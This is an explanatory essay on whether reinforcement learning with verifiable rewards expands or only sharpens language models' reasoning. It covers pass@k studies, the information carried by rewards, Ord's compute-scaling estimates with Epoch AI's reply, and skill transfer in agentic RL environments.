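DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made RL with verifiable rewards famous. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the model's two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format. Neither reward depended on the reasoning, but during training the model began checking its work and reconsidering earlier steps.

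This resembles the prediction by Silver and colleagues in "Reward is enough" that an agent rewarded for one thing will acquire abilities nobody rewarded. But a base model has already read a great deal of writing in which people check their work. To show that RL created the habit of checking, researchers have to rule out that the base model already had it.

### Separating new ability from reliability

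A higher score on one attempt per problem can't settle this, because both explanations predict it. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

RL can make a model far more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average on one attempt has risen from 7.5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 98%, and the RL model's is only 50%.

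If RL taught the model new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts. If the base model catches up, RL probably made the model better at producing solutions it could already find. Researchers often call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which made this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and some used Meta's Llama 3.1. The RL models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about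 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. Two RL models known for strong results on competition problems started nearly 30 points ahead, but their base models eventually overtook them too.

The base models might have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the RL model had done so for 23 of its 25. The base models also caught up with the RL models in programming, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. In addition, the base models already gave reasonable probability to the RL models' solutions.

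*Distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger model, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time had not produced new reasoning, but they left open the possibility that better methods could, including longer training and agents that interact with an environment over many turns.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, contained an early sign of the same pattern. It found that RL improved the answer a model chose by majority vote among its attempts but did not improve pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, however, revisited the pass@k experiments and reported that RL can extend a model's range. Cai and colleagues attribute more optimistic findings of this kind to measures that also take account of the reasoning, so the disagreement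 is partly about which measure to use.

### Better answers or better formatting?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined what RL changes inside a model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from both the base model and its later RL checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. They mainly studied a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights.

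Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. RL strengthened features that respond to arithmetic signs, mathematical notation and breaks between steps, and weakened features that respond to things like the objects and units in a problem. The accuracy gains also came largely from better formatting. The score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when a correct answer counted only inside the required tags, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it counted in any format. Boosting the strengthened features in the base model, without any RL, raised the tags-only score to 19.2%.

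Du and colleagues also ran a plain sampling test with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took the 29 GSM8K problems that the RL model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, and its average chance of solving one on a single random attempt was 23.5%.

This is good evidence that RL taught nothing essential for those problems, but they were fairly easy. A comparison with prompting suggests that difficulty matters. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the RL model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4%. The examples therefore produced less than half of the gain from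 RL on the harder problems.

After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy counting answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The formatting gains came early and quickly, while the reasoning gains were smaller and slower, so a short experiment could find almost nothing except formatting gains. Du and colleagues describe the later gain as genuine reasoning, but they did not test whether it included problems the base model could never have solved.

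### A few decisions that matter

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the specific words that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, on 120 problems from four years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Training with GRPO raised the model's success rate on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

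The base model then wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the RL model's token replaced the base model's. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the success rate reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain from RL.

The RL model almost always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Later substitutions contributed more but were hard to imitate. The RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's success rate to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. The RL model seems to have learned where a particular choice helps, not just how to sound careful.

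Zhang and colleagues also tested a literal version of sharpening, using a sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. On MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain across three models, and on the AIME it gave no consistent improvement over choosing the most likely token at each step. The method struggled with long solutions, so these results don't rule out every form of sharpening, but they suggest that RL is more selective than exaggerating all the base model's tendencies at once.

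The pass@k results for the 4-billion-weight model complicate matters further:

| Percentage of AIME problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The RL model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the mixture solves more problems than the RL model. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. The RL model's choices can therefore be valuable even when its own pass@256 shows no improvement. RL may teach useful decisions but also make the model's attempts too similar to each other, which would hide the benefit at large *k*. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the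 loss of variety is the cause, or that the mixture follows any line of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found that RL's effect is concentrated in a small share of tokens. In a test on mathematical text with Qwen3-14B, the 5% of tokens that changed most accounted for half of the total change. RL changed the model mainly where the base model had been unsure what to write next.

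Verma argues more firmly that RL does not add new ability, under the heading "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". On 30 mathematics problems, RL raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the number of problems solved fell from 20 to 19, which could easily be chance. The RL model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, which is more informative, although ten is still a small number. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but acknowledges not having tested a different recipe for prolonged RL that other researchers say does expand ability.

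### Two studies that found new ability

Cai and colleagues tried to avoid zero-advantage groups. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to sort the problems by difficulty. Next, they chose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability and trained it briefly on a teacher model's solutions to those problems. They then applied ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the cycle three times.

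Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed a test problem on all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 38 previously solved cases became unsolved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

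The result doesn't show that reward alone can do this. The teacher's solutions are a form of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation could extend a model's range. RL may have been necessary to turn so few examples into a broad improvement, but the comparison with plain RL doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's.

The starting scores may also be unreliable. Cai and colleagues give the original Qwen3-8B a pass@256 of 23.3% on the 2024 AIME and 12.2% on the 2025 AIME, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for the base version of Qwen3-8B across the 2022 to 2025 exams. The two versions and test conditions differ, but the gap is large enough that something other than mathematical ability, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length, may have held the starting models back. If so, part of the gain could come from overcoming that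 obstacle.

*KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks AI Research, argues on different grounds that reinforcement learning can add new ability, using agents that search large collections of documents. The agents started from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and practiced on questions that the model wrote after exploring the documents. They were trained on large batches of saved attempts, using a method other than GRPO. One agent's score on writing biomedical reports rose from 66 to 85 after three rounds of training.

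On this task, the best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the base model. Scores rose at every number of attempts, whereas greater consistency alone should have mainly improved single attempts. A second agent, which learned to identify a person or thing from scattered clues, showed a similar change. The trained agent solved, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The researchers had left those questions out of its training, so it had not memorised the answers.

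*KARL* treats this as direct evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities. The report-writing result is less direct, because reports receive a graded score for the facts they include. A higher best score may mean that the agent writes more complete reports, without being able to answer any question it couldn't answer before. For the clue-based questions, sixteen failures are weak evidence that the base model could not succeed, because a model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing sixteen times in a row.

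### Why the results differ

The number of attempts explains part of the disagreement. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped at sixteen attempts, as the *KARL* tests did, they would have found the RL model more than 8 points ahead and might have concluded that it had learned to solve new problems. Its lead disappeared only at 256 attempts. The search agent improved more, scoring higher with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the base model would eventually catch up.

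The length of training also matters, and longer runs have had mixed results. Du and colleagues found reasoning gains that a short run would have missed, but Yue and colleagues observed that pass@256 fell as training continued, even while performance on single attempts improved. Longer training gives a model more chances to find new solutions, but also more time to settle on a narrow set of them. Whether it helps probably depends on whether the training preserves variety and keeps supplying problems that the model solves only sometimes. A curriculum can supply those problems, and a teacher's solutions can let the model learn from problems it never solves on its own.

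Whether RL expands a language model's ability also depends on the starting model. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that this kind of RL works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. The average for plain RL in the curriculum study hides such differences. On MATH-500, plain RL lowered the Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 91.7% to 96.4%.

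The type of task may matter most for AGI. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps in a row right. If it gets each step right half the time, it finishes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 90% a step, it finishes 12% of the time. RL has only sharpened the agent's ability to do steps it could already do, but the improvement on the whole task looks like a new ability, and the base model could not match it in any realistic number of attempts. Search agents work through many steps, so this could explain why *KARL* found a larger shift than the mathematics studies did, although *KARL* did not test this explanation. The same reasoning suggests that sharpening could greatly improve a system's performance on work that consists of many familiar steps, but would help much less with tasks that require an idea the base model almost never produces.

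None of these studies applied RL to the largest commercial models, and most of the mathematics experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. The studies show that common RL methods often improve a model's reliability on problems it could already sometimes solve much more than they help it solve new ones, but these results don't establish a limit on RL in general.

### What pass@k cannot show

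No finite number of attempts can establish what a model is unable to do. Ordinary sampling can produce nearly any sequence of tokens with some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually include a correct solution. A model's range therefore means what it can do within a chosen number of attempts. The measured range also depends on the prompt, the length limit and how random the sampling is.

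Large values of *k* also reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Base models benefit more from guessing because their answers vary more. In sixteen attempts at an AIME problem, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, compared with 8.0 for the RL model. The hand-checked solutions show that guessing does not fully explain the base models' success, but those checks covered only a few dozen problems.

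A high pass@k is also useful only if something can recognise the correct attempt. When a program can test each solution, a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may be useful, though expensive to run. A person who asks for legal advice has no such test and cannot pick the one sound answer out of 256. For such work, doubling the success rate on the first attempt makes the system more useful to people, even if pass@256 doesn't change.

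## The cost of learning from rewards

Even if RL can teach a language model something new, it may cost too much to produce general intelligence. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantified an objection like LeCun's, that a reward carries much less information than text. He argued that RL therefore uses *compute*, or computing power, very inefficiently, and that developers would soon be unable to afford much more of it.

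### How much information a reward carries

Information theory measures information in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a result that is easier to predict carries less. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A task that the model solves half the time gives the maximum of 1 bit per attempt. For a task it solves once in a thousand tries, the formula gives 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. The rare success gives nearly 10 bits, but each failure gives almost nothing because it was predictable. Very easy tasks also give little information per attempt, about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99%.

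A reward that only marks an attempt as a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information. Ord divided that maximum by the length of the attempt in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which the research group Oxford AIGI published in October 2025. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 generated about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a May 2025 update generated about 23,000.

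Predicting text yields far more information per token than RL. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits if the model treats every token as equally likely, and about 11 if it accounts for how common each one is. Ord estimates that even when the model can use the surrounding text, each new token carries about 3 bits, or 30,000 times as much as a token in the RL episode.

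The gap widens for agents that work on long tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved about half of a set of software tasks that take people an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens for each. Training on such tasks would yield at most one bit per million tokens. An agent that manages a project for a month and then learns only whether it succeeded would get one bit for the month.

As a model's chance of success falls toward zero, seeing the correct answer provides more information and a reward provides less. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a thousand, seeing that token provides about 10 bits, while a reward for guessing it provides 0.011 bits on average. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same compute, then getting from one success in 100,000 to one in 10 takes four equal stages, and the reward provides less than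 a tenth of a bit throughout the first three. Pretraining, the text-prediction stage that produces the base model, can take a model through those stages with much less compute. That would explain why RL works so much better on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### What the bit count leaves out

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others. Much of the information in internet text is about details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while a test result is direct evidence of whether a program works. A few relevant bits could improve a model more than thousands of bits about wording.

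Developers can also choose tasks that yield more information. Making the tasks harder as the model improves keeps its success rate away from 0% and 100%. Self-play did this automatically for AlphaZero, because an opponent of equal strength wins about as often as it loses.

Feedback can also be denser. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit. In principle, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Partial credit also requires someone to define partial success, which is easier for a list of facts than for a legal strategy. A value function can provide feedback earlier by estimating the outcome before a long attempt is finished.

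Ord thinks RL has succeeded, despite providing so little information, because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. On this view, heavy RL training makes models less general, so they will show fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The bit count alone cannot establish this hypothesis.

The bit count also doesn't show that RL must slow down. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as prediction, it would start improving later, but each further tenfold increase in compute would help just as much. The gains would shrink only if that ratio grew, which longer attempts could cause. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

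### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Ord's November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses charts that OpenAI published for its first *reasoning models* as evidence of how RL scales in practice. These models learn through RL to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The charts for the first of them, o1, show its AIME score rising with both RL compute and *inference compute*. OpenAI pays for RL compute once, during training, and for inference compute every time the model answers a question. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute.

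A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so Ord concluded that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

These readings are rough. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, gaining 60 points would take about a 4,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart fits Ord's figure better, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and its successor, o3. As Ord's rule predicts, o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this adds little evidence because Ord had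 to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in RL.

RL was still good value at first because developers started with so little of it. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pretraining, using ten times as much RL would raise the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that RL cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

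Each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and Ord also estimated what it would take to match the improvement from one generation to the next. Earlier research suggested that inference compute would have to rise about 1,000-fold for the same gain, which implies a millionfold rise in RL compute. Ord expected "another jump or two" from increasing RL 10-fold or 100-fold, after which gains would no longer be cheap. The October version of the argument, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, had allowed for only one such jump. Ord believed that progress from scaling up pretraining had already stalled, so the remaining option was to scale up inference, which users pay for with every question.

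### Epoch AI's reply

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts part of this. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference often seems cheaper than more RL. But RL can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, and comparing the slopes for RL and inference on one benchmark misses that benefit.

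Epoch AI also considers the data limited. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts for early models. The charts at first had no numbers on the compute axis, although the November paper includes a version with relative values. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. Better methods could make the slope much steeper, and in one published comparison the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of GRPO.

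The cost of inference at a given level of ability also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would cut the price of a $50,000 task to between $5,000 and $10,000 after one year. It cautions that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

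This is a stronger reply to the claim that inference costs will stay high than to the claim about RL. Today's abilities will get cheaper, but developers still have to pay the initial price of the next improvement.

### Fitting a curve to RL training

The comparison of recipes that Epoch AI used comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection and found that its success rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

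*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ).

Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *C* is the compute spent so far, and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61%, and improves with *B* = 2. At *C*ₘ it reaches 43%. Doubling the compute takes it to about 54%, and ten times *C*ₘ takes it to 60.6%. No amount of additional compute can then add half a percentage point or more.

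Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, and repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. Other recipes, including one based on GRPO, had lower ceilings. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also helped, as expected from the entropy formula.

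The ceiling depends on the model and the set of problems. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute, and letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling. Better pretraining can therefore make RL more productive, so it is misleading to treat RL's slope as a constant. Khatri and colleagues left agentic training and denser rewards to later work, so the curve has not been shown to hold in the settings Silver and Sutton are most hopeful about.

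A ceiling may also be hard to see in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the earlier part as well as a curve that levels off. Forecasts from both were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Ord's millionfold figure is an extrapolation far beyond that range.

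### Did progress slow in 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, about 12 points higher than GPT-5 ten months earlier.

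Progress on this measure did not slow in the first half of 2026. But Ord had allowed for another jump or two from RL and for further gains from inference, and the index does not hold inference spending constant. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence about the slope Ord estimated, but stronger evidence against the broader expectation that developers were running out of ways to make models more capable.

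One of Ord's premises has not held up. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also took the figures as evidence against a plateau. Part of the progress in 2026 probably came from better base models.

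Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, but Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes RL.

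Ord had estimated that pretraining for the leading models of 2025 took about 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models thus used less than ten times that amount for pretraining and RL together. They improved without anything near a millionfold increase in RL compute, which suggests that Ord's slope described the methods of 2024 and 2025 more than a fixed property of RL. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. However, Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and its most capable ones may have used more.

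### How much of the progress came from RL?

The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot isolate RL's contribution. Reasoning models have had more RL than earlier models, but they also write longer answers and often start from better base models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in capabilities to reasoning models. The dates match only roughly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed the change in April 2024, five months before o1 appeared.

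The pattern also differs between companies. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Both changes could be due to large-scale RL, if the companies adopted it at different times. Anthropic's could instead be due to AI coding agents speeding up its research, and the index alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

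Kaplan's figures come closer, because pretraining loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different capability scores, something after pretraining probably made the difference. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, includes these OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
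|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. The score also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, with nearly equal loss. These comparisons are hard to reconcile with the view that capability depends on pretraining alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a weaker position that is compatible with them, that other methods mostly harness intelligence supplied by pretraining. A model could need RL to use what it learned from text, as the research on sharpening also suggests.

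RL is only one part of what happens after pretraining. Developers also train models on worked examples and on other models' answers, and o3 uses far more inference compute on a question than GPT-4o does. According to Ord, longer reasoning produced most of the improvement in the first reasoning models, but RL made the longer reasoning useful. Neither would have achieved much alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

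In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the combined effect for 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best scores among open-weight reasoning models, with an error range of 35% to 75%. If the leading commercial models are similar, which Ivanov does not assume, roughly half of recent progress came from something other than better text prediction, and RL accounts for an unknown share of that half.

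To isolate the effect of RL, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL, keep the rest of the training the same, and test them all with the same token budget. OpenAI's chart of o1's training comes close to this for mathematics, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kaplan's figures don't provide that comparison.

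## Whether skills from agentic training transfer to open-ended work

Much of the RL described so far rewards a model for single answers to questions, but office work rarely takes that form. Someone preparing a budget has to find the files, build a spreadsheet, notice that a figure is missing and ask a colleague for it. Companies train models for such work with *agentic RL*, in which a language model uses tools and acts in an environment over many steps. How far agentic RL leads toward AGI depends on how well an agent trained in some environments can do work that nobody has built an environment for.

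### From single answers to many steps

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats RL on single answers as a one-step episode. The model sees a prompt, writes a response and gets a score. An agentic episode has many steps. At each one the model can write text or take an action, such as running a search or clicking a button, and the action may change what it sees next. The model sees only part of its environment, such as one page of a website. The reward may come only when the task is complete, or the designer may add smaller rewards for progress.

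Suppose an agent files an expense claim in nine steps and copies the wrong date at step three. If the only reward is for a correct claim, the missing reward shows that something went wrong but not which step caused it. GRPO then penalizes all nine steps equally.

In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) helped the agent learn more from each episode by also training it to predict what it would see next and to infer which action had caused a change. This raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's success rate from 72.8% to 77.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 56.8% to 67.0% in a simulated online shop. The result supports the view that prediction can supply much of an agent's knowledge even when reward sets its goal. With plain GRPO, this small model had already outperformed Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.3% on ALFWorld without being trained on it.

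Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry about these environments for Epoch AI. They describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, each with tasks and a program that grades the result. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to create, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

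### The case for thousands of environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that enough variety in training will produce general competence. Before GPT-3, developers adapted a language model separately to each task. GPT-3 was trained on such varied text that it could often pick up a new task from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues accept that skills learned through RL in a few environments generalise poorly, but they expect RL across thousands of environments to produce the same ability to pick up new tasks.

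One estimate is that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. By the same estimate, an RL run as large as the leading companies' pretraining would need around 10,000 years' worth of tasks. The same source proposes making these tasks from existing software. An agent would receive a detailed specification of a program and try to build one that behaves identically, and a computer can check whether it does.

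The three authors run Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, they doubt that copying software would be enough to automate all work, because an excellent programmer may be poor at management or at planning outside software.

### Patel's objection

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the boom in environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might use before starting a job. He argues that if models will soon learn at work as people do, training them on Excel and web browsers in advance is pointless, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

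Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and the researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why human workers are valuable, which is that they can learn a task from a colleague's comments. Nobody wants to build one training process for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task.

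Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need these environments only to create an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how machines can learn on the job. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem, and he notes that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills. The second is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

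The PowerPoint argument is weaker evidence of what companies expect than Patel suggests. A company that expected models to be able to learn on the job three years from now would still want to sell one that can use a spreadsheet this year. His dilemma also leaves out the possibility that Barnett and colleagues are counting on, that practice in many environments teaches a model to adapt quickly to a new one. The main question is whether transfer increases as training becomes more varied.

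### How far skills transfer in experiments

To test transfer, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, and then tested every copy in all five.

| Training environment | Gain in that environment (points) | Average gain in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
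| SearchQA (answering questions with search results) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, an agent gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in others. Transfer was better between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details rather than paste in the whole instruction. Training on BabyAI lowered the shopping score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on that list.

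Skills transferred much better within a single environment. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points. Agents trained on all five environments one after another also ended up about as good as an agent trained on a mixture, with little forgetting in most cases. This is encouraging for companies that want to keep adding skills, but it doesn't show that agents will do well in a new environment without training on it.

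Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* which training environments produce the most transfer. In their early experiments at Meta, scores in unseen environments fell as RL went on, even while scores in the training environment rose. Realism mattered less than they might have expected. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared an agent for a simulated science laboratory better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Environments helped more when they gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw also improved transfer.

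If this holds for larger models, training on an exact copy of Salesforce, the sales software, may prepare a model well for using Salesforce but teach general skills poorly. A company that chooses environments for their immediate commercial value could easily buy the wrong ones for AGI.

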